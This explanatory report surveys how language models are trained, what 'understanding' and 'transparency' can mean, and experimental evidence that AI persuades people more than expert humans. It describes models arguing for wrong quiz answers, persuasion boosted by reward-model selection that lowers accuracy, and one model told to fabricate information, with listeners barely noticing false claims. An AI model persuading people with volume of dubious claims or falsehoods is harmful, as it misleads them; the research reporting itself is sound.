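# Whether generative AI can persuade without understanding and make discoveries without transparency

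## What does it mean to persuade without understanding, or to discover without transparency?

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that learns patterns from large collections of material and produces new text, images, sound or computer code. Its best-known form is the large language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text, and then train to answer questions, hold conversations and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models.

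People often claim that generative AI persuades without understanding and makes breakthroughs without transparency. The first claim means that a chatbot can change someone's mind about a medicine or a tax although it grasps nothing of what it writes. The second means that a model can produce a new result in mathematics or science by a route that nobody can follow. Each claim combines several narrower ones, and evidence for one of these often doesn't settle the others. For example, experimenters can measure how far a conversation shifts people's stated agreement with a statement without learning what the model grasps.

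### How developers make a large language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights together determine what the network does with an input. Text enters as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any sequence of tokens, the network returns a probability for each possible next token.

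The first stage is pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, it takes weeks or months and exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples. The network predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. The standard objective, as Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes it, is to minimise a quantity called cross-entropy. For a single token this comes to:

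penalty = −log p(actual next token, given the preceding tokens)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the network gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if it gave it 0.01. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change to each weight would change the penalty, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Pre-training consists of repeating this step, without anyone writing in rules of grammar, facts about medicine or ways of arguing.

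The resulting base model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions well, so developers train it further on curated pairs of instructions and responses. They also use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects which answers people preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it reflects whether an answer is correct, which suits mathematics and computer code. Lin stresses that these later stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a detachable filter. Neither kind of reward requires the model to reach its answer by steps a person could follow.

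Many recent models also produce a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning written out before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares systems with and without this reasoning on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The system without it answered "sugar cube" and explained, line by line, how a sugar cube fits. The reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on a coffee bean. The fluent defence of the wrong answer is a reason not to judge a system's understanding by how persuasively it explains its answers. The chain of thought also calls for some caution, because the model generates it token by token like any other text, and it does not necessarily record the computation that produced the answer.

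The training procedure is therefore easy to specify, but the model it produces is hard to interpret. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that students in a first machine-learning course often write their own version of backpropagation. Anyone who has a trained model's file can also print out every weight. But the weights are unlabeled and too numerous to survey, and they interact nonlinearly. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a leading hypothesis that a network represents a property as a direction across many units, and fits a vast number of these directions into limited space by letting them overlap. This would add a further difficulty, since no single part of the network would hold what it has learned about antibiotics. Interpretability research studies a model's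 internal computations to try to recover this structure after training.

Beckmann and Queloz also argue that we can infer little from the training objective about how a network meets it. "It only predicts the next word" describes the task that developers set. The network may have learned to do that task by crude word counting or by a much more elaborate method, and we need other evidence to find out which.

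### Three claims about persuasion

"It persuades without understanding" can mean any of the following:

- Success at persuasion does not prove understanding. This is a claim about evidence, and it can hold for people as well as machines.
- The mechanism of persuasion does not use understanding. Whatever moves the listener, perhaps the sheer number of facts or a friendly tone, would work as well if the speaker grasped none of it.
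- The system has no understanding. This is a claim about the system itself, whether or not it ever persuades anyone.

Suppose a pharmacist reads a patient a leaflet on why antibiotics will not cure a cold, and the patient stops asking for them. An actor who didn't understand the leaflet might have persuaded the patient equally well, so the patient's change of mind doesn't prove that the pharmacist understands it. But the pharmacist does understand it, so the lack of proof doesn't show that a persuader lacks understanding.

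The pharmacist's knowledge also played no part on this occasion, although the leaflet writer's knowledge presumably did. Similarly, language models learned from text by people who often understood their subjects, so a persuasive answer may owe something to human understanding even if the model has none of its own. If an experiment found that a model's success depended on accurate, relevant facts, it would not show whose understanding supplied them.

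People readily infer understanding from a convincing explanation. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, suggest that they do so because the concept of understanding serves as a proxy. People need to know whom to trust and learn from, usually before they can watch the other person at work for long. They therefore look for signs of understanding, such as a principled explanation, and infer that the person will cope with unfamiliar cases. Queloz and Beckmann allow that the inference can fail among humans, since some people who understand a subject deeply lecture on it badly. With language models, the worry is instead that they may explain well without understanding. Developers train them largely to produce fluent explanations, so a fluent explanation may be weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person.

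### What "understanding" can mean

Disputes about whether a model understands often depend on which kind of understanding the speakers mean. The rule that antibiotics do not work against viruses can illustrate each kind.

Functional understanding is the ability to use a concept reliably in new cases, whatever goes on inside. A system has it to the extent that it correctly advises against amoxicillin for influenza but recognises that the drug might help with a bacterial pneumonia that follows. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) gives a precise definition of this type. It treats a domain as a set of questions, and one of its conditions for understanding the domain is an average score above a fairly high threshold, such as 0.7. People can test for understanding defined this way. Queloz and Beckmann object to treating competence as the whole of understanding. They argue that competence is a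 matter of what someone succeeds in doing, while understanding concerns how the mind is organised, and that observers usually see only a small part of someone's performance, under routine conditions. The philosopher Robert Brandom, whom they cite as an opponent, holds that understanding is just practical mastery.

A system has intentional understanding if its words or thoughts are about things for the system itself, and not only for its readers. ("Intentional" here means "about something", not "on purpose".) The leaflet's ink is about antibiotics only because people write and read it that way, which philosophers call derived intentionality. The pharmacist's thoughts seem to be about antibiotics without anyone else's interpretation, which would make their intentionality original. It is harder to establish whether anything in a language model is like the pharmacist's thoughts than to establish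 that the model performs well. Beckmann and Queloz grant that an internal pattern that becomes active whenever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge might merely correlate with the bridge. On the accounts they draw on, to be about the bridge the pattern must also help cause the model's behaviour concerning the bridge, in a way that explains its success, and it must be possible to apply the pattern wrongly. Critics can reply that even a pattern like that has meaning only for the researchers who study it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), a preprint, rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for both brains and machines. This is a minority view, and readers who accept the distinction need not accept the preprint's conclusion.

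Explanatory understanding means grasping why something is so and being able to say what would change if conditions changed. In the example, it includes knowing that penicillin-type antibiotics attack the bacterial cell wall, which viruses lack. Someone who grasps this can work out, without being told, that penicillin should also fail against a bacterium with no cell wall. Queloz and Beckmann illustrate the difference with the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand, but this would have explained nothing about the planets.

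A pupil who has memorised the rule about antibiotics may apply it well in ordinary cases without knowing why it holds. A model might do the same, or it might give the standard explanation because it is common in its training text, then go wrong when a question changes one of the conditions. Lin recommends describing models by the concrete tasks they reliably perform, and warns against treating a fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires.

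None of these kinds of understanding settles whether a system is conscious, that is, whether it has any experience at all. *Understanding Understanding* lists the absence of consciousness as one ground on which sceptics deny that models understand, separate from the absence of a "world model" and of an intention to communicate. Neither a set of questions about antibiotics nor a correct account of cell walls shows whether a system has experience. Intentional understanding is the kind most closely tied to consciousness, because some philosophers think that only a conscious being can mean anything. On that view, one has to establish by other means that a system is conscious before granting that its words mean something to it.

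### Three claims about transparency

"Breakthroughs without transparency" is also ambiguous. It may mean that people can check a result but not see where it came from, that nobody can trace how the system found the result, or that the developer does not disclose how it made the system.

A checkable result is an output that people can test without knowing how a system produced it. Duede and Davey discuss a 2023 case involving cap sets. A cap set here is a collection of eight-digit strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three different strings have digits that sum to a multiple of 3 at every position. The problem is to find the largest one. Researchers had a language model write short Python programs that generate candidate collections, and a separate program ran and scored each program. Those that ran quickly enough and without obvious error went into a database, and the model received samples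 from it as a starting point for its next attempt. The process eventually produced a cap set of 512 strings; the previous record was 496.

Checking the collection requires no knowledge of the search. For any two different strings, exactly one third string completes a forbidden trio, so a checker needs to go through the 130,816 pairs in the collection and confirm that the third string is never in the collection. This proves that a cap set of 512 strings exists, but not that it is the largest.

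A process is traceable if people can follow its actual steps from question to answer. People could easily inspect the answer the cap-set search produced, but they could trace little of how the search reached it. A log could list every program and its score, but people could not learn from it what in the model's weights led it to propose one line of code over another. Duede and Davey contrast this with the proof of the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours suffice for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had a computer check 1,834 cases, which took over a month. The complete computation is too long for a person to check by hand, but Appel and Haken knew exactly what the program did at every stage because they had written down the method themselves.

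Developer disclosure is what a company tells users, auditors or the state about a model's data, training, tests and limits. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score of the companies assessed fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and computing power among the least disclosed areas. The 2025 edition added new indicators and new companies, so some of the fall may come from these changes. Disclosure also does not make a process traceable, because a developer can publish its data, code and weights and still be unable to say how the model arrived at a particular idea.

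### Where opacity comes from

Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque when its users cannot know or survey its relevant steps. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* quotes Paul Humphreys's version, in which a process is opaque relative to a particular person at a particular time. The same model can therefore be more opaque to a customer than to the engineer who trained it.

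In 2016 Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists them as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Each calls for a different remedy, as the blog post *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) shows.

A company that offers a chatbot through a website but withholds its training data makes the chatbot opaque through secrecy. It may do this to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. Laws can reduce this secrecy, for instance by giving auditors access. Even if the company publishes the code and weights, a judge or journalist without the necessary training cannot make sense of them. Education or expert intermediaries would help. The system's scale and complexity can still make it opaque to experts with full access, so even the engineers who built the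 chatbot may be unable to say why it produced one argument rather than another in a given conversation.

Queloz and Beckmann offer a reason to expect this last kind of opacity. They argue that human understanding tends towards a few simple principles because people have to display it in conversation and teach it to students. A system trained only for predictive accuracy faces no such pressure, so they expect it to tend towards "opaque understanding", which combines strong prediction with illegible complexity. This is a philosophical hypothesis, not a measurement. It also fits a base model better than one further trained on human feedback, which rewards answers that people find clear. Even then, an illegible computation can produce a clear answer.

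Creel asks what skilled users may not know about a computation even when nothing is kept secret from them. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency, those of the algorithm, the structure and the individual run, and argues that a system can have any one kind without the others.

Transparency of the algorithm means knowing the general rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Machine learning involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the network learns. Developers of a language model know the first in full, but they generally do not know the rules by which the trained network classifies, say, a customer's message as sarcastic.

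Structural transparency means understanding how the code carries out the algorithm. A programmer can read the code that runs a language model and explain each operation without knowing how the weights together detect sarcasm. Slowing the computation down would not help much. Creel argues that tracing every step of a large program could take longer than a human lifetime, and that even a complete trace might not show how much each step contributed to the result.

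Transparency of the run means knowing what happened on one occasion when a program ran, including the input data and the hardware. In one of Creel's examples, cosmic rays can corrupt the data stored on balloon-borne telescopes, and nobody would find that error by studying the program. For a chatbot, the record of a run would include the model version, the developer's hidden instructions, any web pages retrieved, and the settings for choosing among probable tokens. Lin notes that these settings affect which answer a user sees. Such a record could show that a false claim about a drug came from a faulty web page, but not the rule by which the network gave that page more weight than a better one.

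## How persuasive are AI systems, and what makes them so?

Researchers who study persuasion usually ask people how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. They compare people who talked to a persuader with a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average agreement afterwards, in percentage points. If people who discussed rent controls with a chatbot end at an average of 64 and the control group ends at 50, the effect is 14 points. Many people may have moved a little, or a few people a long way, so a 14-point effect does not mean that 14% of people changed sides.

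In a well-known early study, published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Participants named a theory, and a chatbot called DebunkBot tried to talk them out of it. In a 2026 preprint, Costello and other researchers reported that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. The 2024 study left it unclear how a chatbot would compare with a skilled and motivated person.

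### Comparisons with human persuaders

One older model only matched experienced debaters. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns, and five raters judged an anonymised transcript. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked 6th of the 21 debaters by average score. Raters generally scored it above the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher on most matters of substance, such as evidence and originality. The raters were judging a contest between two other parties, so the win rate doesn't translate into a persuasive effect.

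Later models did better against campaign advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four models in an experiment with 12,988 Americans in August 2025. It covered two issues, including whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The chatbots raised support for eligibility by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the median chatbot conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. The comparison can help a campaign choose between the two formats, but it does not show that the chatbots argued better than the advocate.

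Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared human and AI persuaders in the same format. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people, and registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions in an online chat, for a median of 14 minutes, with either a person or an AI system, without being told which. The AI systems were versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, instructed to persuade by providing information.

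The human persuaders included randomly chosen laypeople, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and practise for hours, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses.

The AI systems had a larger persuasive effect than every group of human persuaders. Their average effect across the first two experiments was 13.9 points. In the first experiment, the debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller than the AI's. In the third, 19 canvassers from a UK firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, had an effect of 6.9 points, 5.9 below the AI's. Skill also varied little among human persuaders of the same class. The researchers estimated a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a persuader well above the average for their class would still have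 fallen short of the AI.

In the second experiment, debaters returned with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review how persuasive they had been, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The researchers also tested a version of the AI whose messages had to be about as short and as slow to arrive as a debater's.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before a message | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
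|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

The coached debaters tied with the slowed AI but remained behind the unrestricted one. The gap fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points, but this drop does not isolate the effect of coaching, because the two figures come from separate experiments and the second had fewer debaters.

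Making the AI write short messages took some engineering, since the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers reset the target every day so that the average over the whole experiment would match the debaters' average:

new target = (debaters' average − share of sample collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

If the debaters averaged 51 words and the model had averaged 59 by the halfway point, the next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 59) ÷ 0.5, or 43 words. This adjustment matched the lengths overall, not message by message.

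### Persuading people to give money

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can say they agree without giving anything up. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control group who had a non-political conversation, people who talked with the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average and people who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

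The result shows that AI's lead extends from survey answers to donations, though giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice. It is weaker evidence of why the AI was ahead. The researchers changed Claude's instructions for this experiment, telling it to explain concretely what a donation achieves, because earlier work had found that the information-dense conversations that shift attitudes most are less effective at getting people to take political action. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about what their partner had done, from stirring emotion to helping them plan. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who felt convinced may simply have given high ratings on every question.

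### What raises an AI's persuasive effect

The instruction to provide information came from an earlier, larger project. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The study varied the models' size, post-training, instructions and information about the listener.

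Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. The researchers measured size by the computation used in pre-training, and estimated that ten times as much computation adds 1.59 points to the persuasive effect, compared with a baseline of 10.6 points for the leading models of the time. The relationship was clearest among open models that the researchers had themselves trained to converse in the same way. They found no reliable relationship with size among commercial models, whose developers use different and undisclosed methods. Size may matter even less for single messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had found sharply diminishing returns when models wrote one message and did not converse.

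Later training could make a bigger difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.19 points predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment had no detectable effect on persuasion. The other method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points for the open models, from a baseline of 7.3. According to the 2025 preprint, the effect of one model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 to about 9 points,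 matching or exceeding that of one version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, 0.63 points on average.

The procedure helps separate persuasion from understanding, because the reward model selected replies by their predicted effect on the listener. A reply could be selected even if it was false or the persuading model did not understand why it worked.

The researchers also compared instructions. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.34 points, and one to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.60. Storytelling and other techniques from the psychology of persuasion did less well. Two of them, moral reframing (putting a case in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking open questions and sharing experiences), did worse than the basic instruction. The experiment tested only how well the models used these techniques, so they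 may still work for human persuaders.

Personalisation, the "microtargeting" that many people fear, added only 0.43 points on average. The researchers tried telling the model about the listener's initial opinion and reasons, training the model on personal data, and using a reward model that took personal data into account. None of these added more than one point. Personalisation therefore explains little of the persuasive effect in these experiments, though a small average effect could still matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people.

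Conversation itself did add to persuasion. A 200-word message by GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model was 2.94 points more persuasive. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Science* experiments were larger, which made a difference of a few points easier to detect, but the two projects also used different issues and conversations. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* also advises against assuming that a model will persuade in every format.

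### The number of claims

The *Science* study suggested that some instructions and training methods worked better than others because they led models to make more factual claims. The researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, whether true or false, a measure this report calls claim density. For example, "the minimum wage rose last year" would count, while "the minimum wage helps everyone" would be too hard to check. When instructed to use information, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

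When the researchers compared instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the idea further. They reasoned that an AI can make more claims than a person because it can write far more in the same number of turns. If those claims produce the AI's lead, slowing it to a debater's pace should remove much of that lead. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI, and its persuasive effect was 4.2 points smaller.

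Participants' ratings fit this account. When the researchers slowed the AI, ratings of its argument strength and of how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how understood people felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 to 7 points. People also found the slowed AI more humanlike, so it did not lose persuasiveness by seeming more like a machine.

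The researchers then compared average claim density with average persuasive effect in 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. They used a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. Claim density accounted for 89% of the variation between the group averages, and the fit was just as close among the humans alone and among the AI systems alone. When they analyzed the number of claims and the number of words together, the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion.

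They also tested whether humans and AI still differed in persuasiveness after accounting for the number of claims. Excluding the slowed AI, humans were an estimated 0.9 points less persuasive than AI systems making the same number of claims. Including it, humans were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive. Neither difference was statistically significant. The reversal may mean that the slowed AI was somewhat less persuasive than expected from its 12 claims, perhaps because cutting its messages also removed explanations that made the claims convincing.

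This evidence does not establish that claims cause the persuasion. There are only thirteen averages, and the groups differed in many ways besides claim density, including who the persuader was. Averages can also fit closely when the relationship within individual conversations is much weaker. The slowed AI is better evidence of cause because the researchers assigned it at random, but it changed the length of messages, the delay before them and the number of claims all at once. An experiment to isolate the effect of claims would have to vary their number while keeping length and pace the same.

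The slowed AI also kept about 70% of its effect with a third of the claims, since subtracting 4.2 points from an average of 13.9 leaves roughly 10. At the earlier estimate of 0.30 points per claim, 25 fewer claims would have reduced the effect by about 7.5 points. The comparison is rough because the models and issues differed, but it suggests that the first dozen claims add more to the persuasive effect than the next two dozen.

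Chen and colleagues reused the information instruction from the *Science* study. In their first experiment, it made little difference on average. It reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, but was slightly more persuasive than a plain instruction for the other three models. Across both experiments, they report that the instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT models substantially less so. These results show that telling a model to use more information does not reliably make it more persuasive. They do not refute the claim-density account, because telling a model to use facts is not the same as increasing its claim density.

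Even if claim density causes much of the effect, it could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot distinguish these possibilities with their data.

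Whether persuasion uses understanding depends partly on what listeners respond to. If they respond to the number of claims, a persuader who doesn't understand the subject could succeed by reciting a list. If they respond to the argument that meets their own objection, the persuader has to recognise the objection and find a suitable reply, which takes at least functional understanding of the topic. The experiments varied how many claims models made but did not compare relevant claims with an equal number of irrelevant ones, so they don't show that the content is dispensable. They also did not test whether the models understand the arguments they use.

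### Accuracy, and whether listeners notice

Most of the models' claims in the *Science* study were accurate. A model with web search rated 81% of them as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was given the information instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points, while training on successful conversations raised it by 4.9 points but didn't change their persuasiveness.

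The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would have an effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in such conversations would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

A further test found no evidence that false claims persuade better than true ones, although this pattern might suggest that they do. The researchers told one model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasive effect did not increase. The test was weak because it made few additional claims false, but in the wider data, too, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests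 in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model asked for ever more facts may run out of reliable ones and start adding worse ones, which would make inaccuracy a by-product of high claim density.

In the 2026 experiments, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation between the 13 group averages, compared with 89% for all claims. With so few groups, this difference is only weak evidence that false claims also contribute to persuasion. Stronger evidence comes from the participants, who said after the conversation whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation between these ratings and the partner's actual share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly related as accurate ones to participants' sense that they had learned a lot.

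A person can therefore leave a conversation feeling well informed, with little sense of how much of the information was false. Participants in the experiment were asked to hold a conversation, not to check claims, and they might have noticed more of the false ones with a warning, more time or a search engine. An automated system scored the claims for accuracy, and it will have misjudged some. Even so, a correlation so close to zero gives little reason to expect people to filter out false claims as they chat.

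Human advocates also mislead people. In the 2026 experiments, some AI systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. How much misinformation a persuasive AI spreads will therefore depend on the model and the instructions it gets from whoever deploys it.

### True and false answers in a paid quiz

Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so it is hard to tell whether persuasion has left someone better or worse informed. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Other researchers often cite the study under another lead author's name, Philipp Schoenegger.

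In the first experiment, 888 people answered ten two-option questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions and future events, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. The persuader argued for the right answer on a random selection of questions and for the wrong one on the others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

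People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and to 78.0% when a human did. It fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62.4% when a human did. Claude was therefore more persuasive than the human persuaders whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one.

The persuader's success in the quiz did not show that it was telling the truth, or even trying to. Claude may still have known the answers. The researchers told it which way to argue, and knowing why an answer is right may help a persuader argue against it.

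A second experiment, using the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, gave less consistent results. On the types of question that both experiments covered, DeepSeek was no better than the first experiment's human persuaders at steering people towards right answers, but it was better at steering them towards wrong ones. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments.

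Quiz takers also became harder to persuade. Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because of the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had remained highly confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the rate at which they chose Claude's answer fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no such drop when the persuader was human.

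This qualifies the finding that listeners miss false claims. In the quiz, someone who already knew an answer could catch the persuader being wrong, and then had a reason to discount what came next. In a political conversation with 37 claims, most people won't already know whether most of them are true. But the quiz analysis was exploratory and does not prove that catching an error caused the later resistance.

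### Does AI persuade by sounding certain?

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded partly by expressing more conviction than people do. They counted hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply", and maximizers such as "completely" or "totally". Claude used more maximizers than the human persuaders, and quiz takers complied more often with persuaders who used them. Hedges and boosters did not explain Claude's lead over the human persuaders.

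In an analysis that considered several features of the text together, maximizers accounted for only about 1.4 of the 7.9 points by which Claude led. Word count accounted for an estimated 4.8 points, but that estimate was so imprecise that the true contribution could have been zero. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14, so Claude could have won mainly by writing more. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive, which also suggests that maximizers are at most one factor among several.

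Conviction did not explain AI's advantage in the 2026 experiments. The AI systems used fewer maximizers and boosters than the human persuaders but were still more persuasive. They also hedged less, but controlling for all three kinds of word did not reduce their lead. Expressed certainty may still have helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet with short quiz questions, since the 2026 experiments tested later models on arguments about policy. Counting words is also a crude measure of conviction, because a writer can state a doubtful figure flatly without using any of these words. The volume of information fits the 2026 results better, although its effect has not been fully separated from those of length and pace.

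### Who took part, and how long the effects lasted

These results come from paid volunteers in online studies who agreed to read and reply to messages on a subject the researchers chose. The median conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes, and many people would close a chat window long before that. People who would never choose to have such a conversation may also respond differently to one.

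Text suits a system that can write 294 words in under a second. A human persuader may do better face to face, where speaking speed limits everyone and personal presence may matter more. To keep out AI-written answers, the 2026 experiments also prevented people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. Outside the laboratory, a canvasser with prepared messages could work faster. The human persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, so the AI may not be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

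How people view the source also affects whether it persuades them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Telling participants in a short message that the model was biased against their party reduced the correction's effect by 28%. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, found other reasons for resistance in transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy study. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one told it that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Average effects don't show these reactions, which is one reason Wardle and colleagues want researchers to study what people say in these conversations as well as how their ratings change.

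They also object that most experiments measure only a short-term change in attitude, although persuasion can include lasting changes in belief and behaviour. In the available follow-ups, most of the AI's immediate effect had faded. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. For the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

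The AI was therefore still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. Because some effect lasted this long, participants probably had not merely told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. But when participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, those who had talked with the AI did not donate detectably more than those who had talked with canvassers or those in the control group. Nearly all of this evidence concerns one or a few conversations per person. Someone who consults a chatbot every day might be persuaded repeatedly, and the experiments do not show whether the effects would accumulate or fade each time.

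## Do models that argue well understand the argument?

Measuring how far listeners change their minds does not show what the persuader understands. Plato raised this problem in the *Gorgias*, a dialogue from about 380 BC. The orator Gorgias says he used to visit patients with his brother, a doctor, and boasts that when the doctor couldn't persuade a patient to take a medicine or undergo surgery, he could, using only rhetoric. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before the citizens' assembly for the post of city physician, the orator would win.

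Socrates answers that this works only on a crowd of people who don't know medicine either. The orator can persuade them without knowing the subject, as long as he seems to them to know more than the experts. Socrates calls this a knack learned by practice, because the orator can't explain why his methods work.

Gorgias's story shows that a persuader can succeed without medical knowledge, but not without any understanding. He presumably had to grasp what the doctor was proposing and what the patient feared. The story also relies on medical knowledge, since his brother, a doctor, chose the treatment. Similarly, it helps to ask separately whether a chatbot understands the subject, the argument and the listener.

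### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a modern version of Socrates' complaint in his essay *On Bullshit* (1986), which distinguishes the bullshitter from the liar. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, as long as it serves his purpose.

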